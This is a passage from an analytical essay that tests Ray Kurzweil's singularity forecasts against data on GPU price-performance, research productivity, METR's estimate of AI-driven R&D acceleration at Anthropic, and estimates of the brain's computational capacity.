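The RTX 5090 is a consumer card for home computers, so it is closest to the $1,000 machines Kurzweil had in mind. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, it performs 3,352 trillion "AI" operations a second. That is a peak figure for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros. Even on this generous count, the curve is 65 times too high at the card's base launch price of $2,000. Few people could get one at that price in 2026. During a memory shortage, The Next Web found one Asus version listed at $4,982, and Gizmodo reported that some models sold for close to $5,000, which worsened price-performance for those buyers.

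All these figures overstate how much computing a dollar buys. They leave out the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer, and they use the chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs seldom reach, partly because chips have to wait for data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 of the company's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use. It found that the rate at which a GPU can fetch data from memory, per dollar, grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Ignoring inflation lowers the figures, because $1,000 was worth more in 2005 than it is now, but correcting for it would less than double them.

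The doubling time of price-performance matters more for the future than the present gap does. Epoch AI's latest estimate, for 2023 to 2025, is 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. The 1.7-year estimate is about twice the 0.9 years that Kurzweil's curve requires. Price-performance hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over the longer period from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year at 16 bits and 31.3% at 32 bits, which means doubling times of about two years and two and a half years. An older Epoch AI study put the doubling time at 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.46 for GPUs in general. Progress may have sped up slightly since, or the latest estimate may just reflect a good generation of chips.

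### One paradigm after another

Critics of long extrapolations often point out that exponential growth always ends, as when rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food. Kurzweil used the same example in 2001 and agreed that every particular technology, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-shaped curve in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He argued that when one paradigm nears its limits, engineers turn to another, and the new S-curve takes over before the old one flattens.

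Kurzweil counted five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census, the relay-based machines of wartime codebreakers, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, and thought that three-dimensional circuits would replace flat chips. Carbon nanotubes were his favourite candidate. He expected matter and energy to limit computing eventually, but not this century.

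The record supports part of this defence. A prediction in 1945 that computing would stop improving once vacuum tubes reached their limits would have been badly wrong. But Kurzweil had only four changes of paradigm to generalise from, and they don't show that a replacement has to be ready in time. A graph of price-performance also leaves out the many technologies that engineers tried but that never made a cheap computer.

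The sixth paradigm has not arrived in the form he described. Most processors are still flat pieces of silicon, and much of the recent improvement has come from designing them for a narrower job. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. These circuits and the 16-bit hardware introduced a year earlier raised performance at 16-bit precision about tenfold, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Chipmakers then moved to shorter numbers. That source of progress will run out soon, since going from 4 bits to 1, the minimum, would allow only two more halvings.

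Kurzweil could call this specialisation the sixth paradigm. But if any improvement counts as a new paradigm, no evidence could refute the theory. The speed of progress is a better test. Growth continued after clock speeds stopped rising, as he said it would, so his defence works against anyone who expected it to stop. However, the doubling time has not kept shrinking, so the defence does not support his claim of double exponential growth.

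### Why 2029 depends on software

The date 2029 does not come from the curve alone, since Kurzweil expected the hardware well before then. He thought supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, which was only a year too early. His dates for $1,000 machines varied. In answers to questions about the 2005 book, he said they would match a brain by 2020, three years earlier than in the appendix.

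Kurzweil allowed the remaining years for software. He has always said that powerful enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and he expected to find the software of intelligence by studying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument from the book. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of brain measurements were doubling in size about as fast, and researchers were quickly turning the new data into working models. He concluded that understanding of the brain must also be growing exponentially and would be ready at about the same time as the hardware. By 2005 researchers had modelled a couple of dozen regions of the brain, and Kurzweil considered it conservative to expect models of all of them by the mid-2020s. Adding a few years to build a machine from what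 researchers had learned gives the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil's software argument is much weaker than his hardware argument. For hardware, he gave a starting point, a rate of growth and a target, which together fix a date, but for software he gave only a rate. If scans get twice as sharp every year, they will be a thousand times sharper in ten years, but that doesn't establish how sharp they need to be or how long it takes to turn a scan into a program that can think. AI Impacts makes a similar complaint, that Kurzweil expects software to develop fast without measuring its progress in years or comparing it with the hardware.

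His 2029 forecast is therefore partly a judgement about how hard the problem is, so whether it comes true will be weak evidence about his curve. The hardware shortfall barely weakens the forecast. At late-2025 prices, chips with a peak speed of 10^16 cps cost about $114,000, which is far more than $1,000 but trivial for an AI company. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2029, the price of chips will be a poor explanation.

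Kurzweil's test for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, under rules that he considers much harder than the usual ones. He thinks a machine able to pass would be far better than people in most fields and would have to hide it, because if it could solve any mathematical problem instantly, the judges would know it wasn't human.

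### Seven steps to 2045

The later date relies on price-performance much more heavily. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, the argument runs as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps.
2. People spent more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005, and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers built in a single year in the early 2030s will have a capacity of at least 10^26 cps.
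4. All living human brains together have a capacity of about 10^26 cps, so the new computers of each year will match the whole of humanity.
5. Machines will also use their capacity better than brains do, because they are more accurate and can always run at full speed.
6. Even so, this will not be the singularity, because it will not expand human intelligence profoundly enough.
7. By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps, and the computers built in one year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. That will be profound enough.

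Kurzweil's curve does not reach 10^26 cps for $1,000 until 2049. In 2045 it gives 10^24.4, about a fortieth as much, so a trillion dollars' worth of computers would be about 24 million times as powerful as humanity, not a billion times. The first step doesn't fit the curve either, because the curve reaches 10^17 in 2026, several years before the early 2030s. The book also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, up to 10^29 cps a year, which is closer to the curve. The spending differs too, since Kurzweil's appendix puts the resources available for computing at about a trillion dollars a year already in 2005. These discrepancies are small for a forecast made forty years ahead, but they show that 2045 is a rough estimate that nobody can simply read off the curve.

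AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil meant to compare all machine intelligence with all human intelligence, but counted only the computers built in one year. If production doubles every year and no computer ever wears out, the total stock is twice the latest year's production (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), so correcting this mistake would bring the date forward by only one year. AI Impacts also thinks that annual production and total stock are probably similar in practice.

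The advantages of machines in the fifth step don't prove that they are superior, because a machine that is more accurate than a brain and runs at full speed all day may still be worse overall if it is bad at something else. But this step matters less than it seems, since a margin of a billion allows for machines that use their capacity very badly.

The margin itself is the weakest part. Kurzweil never explained why matching all of humanity every year would not be disruptive enough while exceeding it a billion times would be. The number seems to come from the budget. He picked the time when $1,000 would buy as much computing as all human brains, and a trillion dollars contains a billion such sums. With the same budget and his own curve, other margins give very different dates:

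| Capacity of one year's new computers | Date on the curve |
|---|---|
| Equal to all human brains | 2026 |
| A thousand times as great | 2034 |
| A million times as great | 2042 |
| A billion times as great | 2049 |

So the choice of margin can move the singularity by more than twenty years, and the law of accelerating returns gives no basis for choosing it. AI Impacts suggests that a margin of a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened. On that reading, 2045 is the latest date for the singularity, but Kurzweil presents it as the date when the singularity will happen.

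### What he kept and changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, Kurzweil keeps both dates and says that progress is on schedule. He expects AI to improve itself during the 2030s while people connect their brains to cloud computers, and he expects people and AI to have merged by 2045. He stresses that the singularity is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite.

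His new figures for hardware fall below the old curve. He calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out, after inflation. The curve rises more than 200,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, so by Kurzweil's own figures the improvement was about a twentieth of what the curve predicted. He now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which agrees with the 11,200 figure and is longer than the one year he claimed in 2005. Progress was still faster than between 1959 and 2005, when the average doubling time, worked out from his figures, was about twenty months.

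Kurzweil also no longer emphasises the double exponential. In 2001 he stressed that the trend was not a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but in the introduction to the 2024 book he describes it as roughly straight since 1939, which means plain exponential growth.

Kurzweil kept the 2045 date but also lowered the threshold for the singularity. Instead of a billionfold margin, he now expects people to expand their minds "many millions-fold" by then. If everyone did so, the total would be millions of times greater than human intelligence today, which is still hundreds of times less than a billionfold.

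He lowered his estimate of the brain's capacity as well, from 10^16 to 10^14 cps. This nearly cancels the hardware shortfall for a single brain, because 10^14 cps is roughly what $1,000 bought at the end of 2025. If price-performance now keeps doubling every 1.7 years, and people spend $1 trillion a year on computing, his milestones move as follows:

| Milestone | Kurzweil's date in 2005 | At the measured pace, brain at 10^16 cps | At the measured pace, brain at 10^14 cps |
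|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys one brain's capacity | 2020 or 2023 | 2037 | 2026 |
| A year's new computers match all human brains | Early 2030s | 2043 | 2032 |
| They exceed all human brains a billionfold | 2045 | 2094 | 2083 |

With the old estimate of the brain, computers match humanity at about the time Kurzweil expected the singularity, although he thought that milestone too modest to count as one. With the new estimate, his date for matching humanity looks right again. The billionfold margin still comes decades late, by 49 years with the old estimate and 38 with the new, because it takes thirty more doublings after computers match humanity, or 51 years at 1.7 years per doubling. Extending a three-year trend to the 2090s is at least as risky as anything Kurzweil did, so the last row is better evidence of how much his date depended on acceleration than of what will happen late in the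 century.

Companies could make up some of the difference by spending more, as they have been doing. According to Epoch AI's data, purchases of AI chips rose from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If spending and price-performance kept growing at the rates of those years, each year's new chips would reach 10^26 cps in about 2032, even without the lower estimate of the brain. But companies would then be spending about $140 trillion a year on chips, roughly the output of the world economy. Long before that, further growth would have to come from cheaper chips or from programs that do more with the same hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that better software often brings large speed-ups of its own, which Kurzweil's curve does not include.

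## Whether technical progress as a whole accelerates

Kurzweil derived his dates for the singularity from progress in computing, but he expected it to change medicine, work and nearly everything else. His forecast therefore requires computing to keep improving quickly and other technologies to keep up with it, and critics doubt that either will happen.

### An exponential or the start of an S-curve

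The physicist Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), objected that growth in nature follows S-curves, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, shows how alike they are. If *y* is the size of the growing quantity, *K* its ceiling and *r* its growth rate at the start, then its growth rate at any moment is

r(1 − y/K)

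| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 95% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

A quantity at 5% of its ceiling still grows at 95% of its original rate, and the scatter in most data would hide so small a slowdown. But it can double only just over four more times before it reaches the ceiling, while Kurzweil's curve requires about 45 doublings between 2005 and 2045.

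The philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of world population in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted past population figures with a curve that became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper, so about 8.3 billion people were alive on that date.

Modis's objection is weaker than it looks, because the data fail to rule out a nearby ceiling but don't show that one exists. Kurzweil also accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, and his argument relied on a new technology taking over each time. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whose objection to extrapolation Vinge partly conceded, explained the long run of Moore's law differently. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008) he pointed out that chipmakers had adopted the law as their road map and spent vast sums to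 meet it. If he is right, there is no reason to expect a field without such a plan and budget to follow the same curve.

Nordmann complained that enthusiasts extended the curve to other fields. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that sending each bit took great concentration, and that faster electronics would not change this. The devices were not that fast by 2020, but in 2023 two teams in California got past the limit he described with interfaces that paralyzed people used by trying to talk. These decoded 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

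### A six-week wait for a book

Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005 in *Singularity draft review*, which he republished in October 2026. He thought progress outside computing and communications had become very slow. Anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach Australia from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. He also wrote that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

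One commenter replied that the law caused the delay, since a local publisher or a licensed download would have spared him the wait. That is a fair point about books, but it doesn't apply to cars.

Comparisons of technical progress across lifetimes depend heavily on who lists the changes. Nordmann compared his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to computers and reproductive medicine. A reader of his article at first shared his impression that progress had slowed, but changed his mind after listing developments since 1957, from heart pacemakers to container shipping.

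For *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy laboratory, took about 7,200 important innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year for every billion people, roughly the rate of 1600. He also found that US patents per person had peaked in 1915.

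Kurzweil and other critics of Huebner called the list arbitrary. Historians need time to recognize which inventions mattered, so recent decades will tend to look less inventive than they were. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler preferred to track measures of what technology can do, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing.

Dividing by population is a bigger problem. Seven innovations a year per billion people meant about 4 innovations in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, so by Huebner's figures the world was innovating more than ten times as fast in 2005 as in 1600. The total matters more for the pace of change, because once one person has invented something, everyone else can use it. The fall in innovations per head means that each one now takes more people.

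Death rates are easier to compare across a century than inventions. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, Freddie deBoer notes that 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 30 in 1950, about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 now. He concludes that most of the progress came before the digital age. He is right if progress is measured in lives saved per thousand births, but in percentages infant mortality fell by 70% between 1900 and 1950 and by about 70% again between 1970 and now. Measured in percentages, as Kurzweil measured computers, infant mortality has fallen at a steady rate for more than a century, and computers have not sped up the decline.

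### How much of the economy computers can speed up

Rapid progress in one sector has little effect on the whole economy if that sector is small. Suppose people spend 5% of their money on computing, which improves by 70% a year, and the rest on things that improve by 1% a year. The economy then improves by about 4.5% a year. That rate drops to 1.7% if computing's share falls to 1%, and exceeds 35% if its share rises to half.

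Whether the share grows or shrinks depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people buy more of something when its price falls by 1%. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less. The share grows when the elasticity is above one and shrinks when it is below one.

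Quiggin used this in 2005 to describe two futures. In one, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth fades. In the other, digital technology takes over one activity after another, and each then improves at the speed of computing. He thought this had already happened in communications, where the rate of technical progress had jumped from 4% or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. His own example, from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in fifteen years, works out at nearer 50%. Growth would stay at its usual 3% or so only if the elasticity were very close to one, and Quiggin suspected that it was slightly above one. He wasn't convinced that the singularity was near, but unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he did not rule out an unprecedented economic boom.

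In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin applies the argument to AI. He compares a takeover of the economy by superintelligent machines with a future in which AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged. He remains undecided, though in late November he found the second "a bit more plausible". The recent boom in AI chips seems to support the first, since purchases rose sharply while computing became cheaper. But AI companies bought those chips in the hope of future customers, and Quiggin asks whether those customers will pay enough.

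In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that a singularity is near. In his model, growth takes off only if information can easily replace other inputs to production. As that point approaches, productivity should grow faster, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. He ran seven tests, mostly on American data. Five were evidence against a singularity. The two that supported one measured capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. Both shares were rising so slowly that he estimated economic growth would not reach 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, for a century or more.

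Nordhaus's tests count against the idea that decades of exponential progress in computing had already begun to speed up everything else, because faster productivity growth should then have been easy to find. However, his data end before the AI boom, and someone who expects a sudden takeoff would not expect much warning in the national accounts.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Another way to measure progress is by how many researchers it takes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers. For chips, the growth rate was roughly constant at about 35% a year, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose eighteenfold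 between 1971 and 2014.

Other fields have done worse. Thorstad cites figures showing that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch.

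The eighteenfold rise supports Hanson's remark in 1998 that extra engineers had only kept the doubling time steady. But in those 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, so each doubling made the next only about 14% harder on average. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimated that each doubling of productivity makes it eight or nine times as hard to keep growing at the same rate.

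The critics are right that computing is a poor guide to technology in general, because chips improved more easily than almost everything else. But an intelligence explosion would depend on machines getting better at designing machines, not on progress in fields such as farming, and on that point the chip figures favor Kurzweil.

### If intelligence gets harder to improve

Good's ultraintelligent machine would start an intelligence explosion only if it could design machines more intelligent than itself. In 2014 the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam worked through an example in which it could not. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. If the human designers have intelligence 1, and a designer of intelligence *c* can solve problems of difficulty *c*, then a machine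 of intelligence 2 can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4. That mind is more intelligent than the humans but less intelligent than the machine that designed it, so the explosion never starts.

The example doesn't explain how the machine of intelligence 2 was built, since by the same rule designers of intelligence 1 can design only a mind of intelligence 1. If they built it in a year, they must be better at design than Naam assumed, and a designer of intelligence *c* can build a mind of intelligence 2√*c* in a year. The machine's successor then has an intelligence of 2.8, and the next two reach 3.4 and 3.7. Each machine improves on the last, but none exceeds 4.

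Giving the machines more time removes this ceiling. If the people need one year to raise intelligence from 1 to 2, the machine needs two years to get from 2 to 4, and its successor needs four years to get from 4 to 8. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so intelligence rises in a straight line. It would keep doubling every year only if the number of machines at work also doubled every year.

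The usual reply to arguments from diminishing returns is that research effort can grow faster than difficulty. Thorstad quotes a formula from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate at which intelligence improves equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. When machines do the designing, each improvement also raises the effort. Suppose that every doubling of intelligence doubles the effort. If each doubling also makes further progress 14% harder, as with chips, growth accelerates, but if it makes progress eight times harder, as in the economy at large, growth soon dies away. Naam's assumption that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence is one guess between the two. Nobody has measured the true figure for intelligence, partly because there is no agreed unit.

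Bostrom expected the difficulty to stay low for some time. For instance, programmers who had copied a brain into a computer could simplify the copy, and they could train a machine on everything in the Library of Congress or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but thinks they prove little, because each is a quick gain that may soon run out. He adds that humanity already has the knowledge in the library and has made only limited progress with it.

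Thorstad has four objections to an intelligence explosion besides the rising difficulty of research. Two of them are that such a large claim needs far more evidence than anyone has offered, and that growth will run into physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the time needed to build chip factories. Both are reasonable, though a forecaster could accept them and still expect a great deal of growth before it reaches those limits.

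His third objection is that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If a tenth of a program's running time goes to steps that nobody can speed up, the program can never run more than ten times faster. Waiting for factories or experiments limits research in the same way. This is a strong argument against infinite growth but a much weaker one against early dates, because at ten times the speed, twenty years of research would still take only two.

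Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. The pattern is real, but whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. In 2025 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published a candidate based on how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks. It found that the length of the tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

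None of these objections addresses Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that they would then far surpass it.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Until recently nobody could check whether AI was speeding up its own development, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR try. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reading internal data and holding about fifteen interviews for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

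METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

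METR was confident that the amount of computing used for training had not grown faster than before, so something else must explain the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

At one company, over one year, research effort grew faster than the difficulty of the research. This is the best evidence so far against the view that diminishing returns will cancel out AI's contribution to AI research. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, for much the same reasons as Thorstad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

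The estimate is still rough. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models' scores depend less than others' on practice with the tests. The pace before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on everything else.

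Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining the speed-up would give other developers "a road map" for going faster (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). That may well be true, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgment.

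Researchers' own estimates are much higher. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), some Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people who used AI tools said the tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

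The growth in Anthropic's code, which Clark cited as evidence, is easier to count. The company reported that its daily amount of code in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times that of 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate the effect on research, assuming that the new code is as good as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work matter equally, a common economic formula multiplies their output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa found that output more than doubled under all the standard models. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. One reason to doubt the estimate is that the extra code may be code that people would not have bothered to write when it took more effort, so a team that tests eight times as many ideas may still find good ones about as often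 as before.

Even when engineers really do work faster, AI progress speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labor, experiments also need computers, and better algorithms are only part of what makes a model better. This is an example of Thorstad's bottleneck. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup for the whole process is therefore much more striking than a survey in which individuals claim to work twice as fast.

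People still direct the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but falls well short of them in judging which goals to pursue. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes fully autonomously, though some expected that to change soon. Good's argument requires machines that design their successors, and a company where people choose the experiments does not yet have such machines.

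A doubled pace also falls short of an explosion, which requires the rate of progress to keep rising. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate and no faster, everything in AI will arrive in half the time, but the growth will otherwise look as it did before. METR saw a significant risk that the rate would keep rising, because it found no shortage of computing, data or ideas that would hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it said it was not confident in its latest view.

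## How much computation and design information a brain contains

To turn a rate of progress into a date, a forecaster needs a target, and Vinge and Kurzweil both took theirs from the human brain. In a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein told Kurzweil that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he thought, so a machine might take longer to match it. Kurzweil replied that even if he had underestimated the brain by a factor of a billion, the error would delay his forecast date by only 26 years.

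That reply concerns computation, the number of calculations a machine must perform each second to do what a brain does. But a brain could also be intricate because its design takes a great deal of information to write down. A program of a few hundred characters can print digits of pi indefinitely, so it takes little information to specify but can use any amount of computation. A telephone directory holds millions of entries, yet looking one up takes hardly any computation. Faster computers make up for an underestimate of the computation, but they help much less if the design needs more information than expected, since somebody still has to find that information.

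### Counting signals at synapses

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels on to other cells. Most estimates of the brain's computation multiply the number of times spikes reach synapses each second by the number of calculations needed to reproduce the effect of each arrival.

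In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil did this for a simulation that includes the complicated responses of every neuron and connection:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations per signal = 10^19 cps

Without the last factor, the product is 10^16, which is also Kurzweil's figure for functional simulation, where a program reproduces what a brain region does without copying every neuron and molecule. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, explained that he had reached this figure separately, using four approaches based on programs that already imitated parts of the brain. Their estimates ranged from 10^14 to 10^16, and he chose the highest to be cautious.

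One of these programs, from the University of Texas, simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. It needed 10^8 cps, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, a whole brain of 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 cps. Another program, by the engineer Lloyd Watts and his colleagues, worked out where sounds come from, and scaling it up to the whole brain gave 10^14 cps. The weakness of this method is that people imitate the parts of the brain they understand best. If those parts are also the simplest, the totals are too low.

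### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, whose estimate Vinge borrowed, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, explained, about a million nerve fibers leave the retina, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs take about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina processes about ten images a second:

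10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its computing power at 10^14 instructions per second. That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he acknowledged was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed instead that efficient programs would imitate groups of about a thousand neurons.

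The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith checked this calculation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long study for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He pointed out that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to changes in light. After Moravec made his estimate, researchers trained neural networks to predict the signals that leave the retinas of salamanders and monkeys. Carlsmith estimated that these networks use 10^7 to 10^8 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) for each output cell, where Moravec had allowed 1,000. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition, and is close enough to Kurzweil's "calculation" for estimates this rough.

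Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. The brain has at least a thousand times as many neurons as the retina but up to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which ratio is used, the newer networks imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a whole brain, and Moravec's figure for the retina implies 10^12 to 10^15.

Carlsmith was probably right to give the higher range little weight. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the response to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. Another network can name the objects in ten color photographs a second, each with many more pixels, using about half as much computation. Networks that predict a cell's exact signals may well use much more computation than seeing requires.

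### About one spike a second

Carlsmith relied more on counting spikes at synapses, as Kurzweil had done for his detailed simulation, but with different numbers:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Kurzweil assumed a hundred signals a second at each connection. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain could not supply enough energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation that neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the brain normally consumes, and at 13 a second they would use more than the whole body does.

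At the low end, a spike takes one operation because it raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount, which is a single addition. The allowance of 100 operations covers more complicated effects, such as the signal's rise and fall over several milliseconds. With 10^14 synapses, one spike a second at each synapse and 100 operations per spike, the total is 10^16 operations per second. So Kurzweil's figure for functional simulation could be right even though his firing rate was about a hundred times too high.

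Simulating a brain also requires computing when each neuron fires. A common simple model of this takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or around 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the whole brain.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Both figures estimate what should be enough, and the minimum could be lower. He compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not the fewest that would work.

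His experts disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions. Some would trust a simple model unless someone showed that it left out something important, while others would assume that all the chemistry mattered unless someone showed otherwise. The evidence does not settle which starting point is better, because researchers cannot record all the signals entering a living neuron and usually don't know what task its circuit performs.

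The range is wider still for whole-brain emulation, which has to reproduce a particular brain's internal workings as well as its abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware would need to run at 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. The range is this wide because nobody knows which biological details matter. Its top end is a poor guide to the arrival of human-level AI, which does not require an emulation.

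### An artificial network for a single neuron

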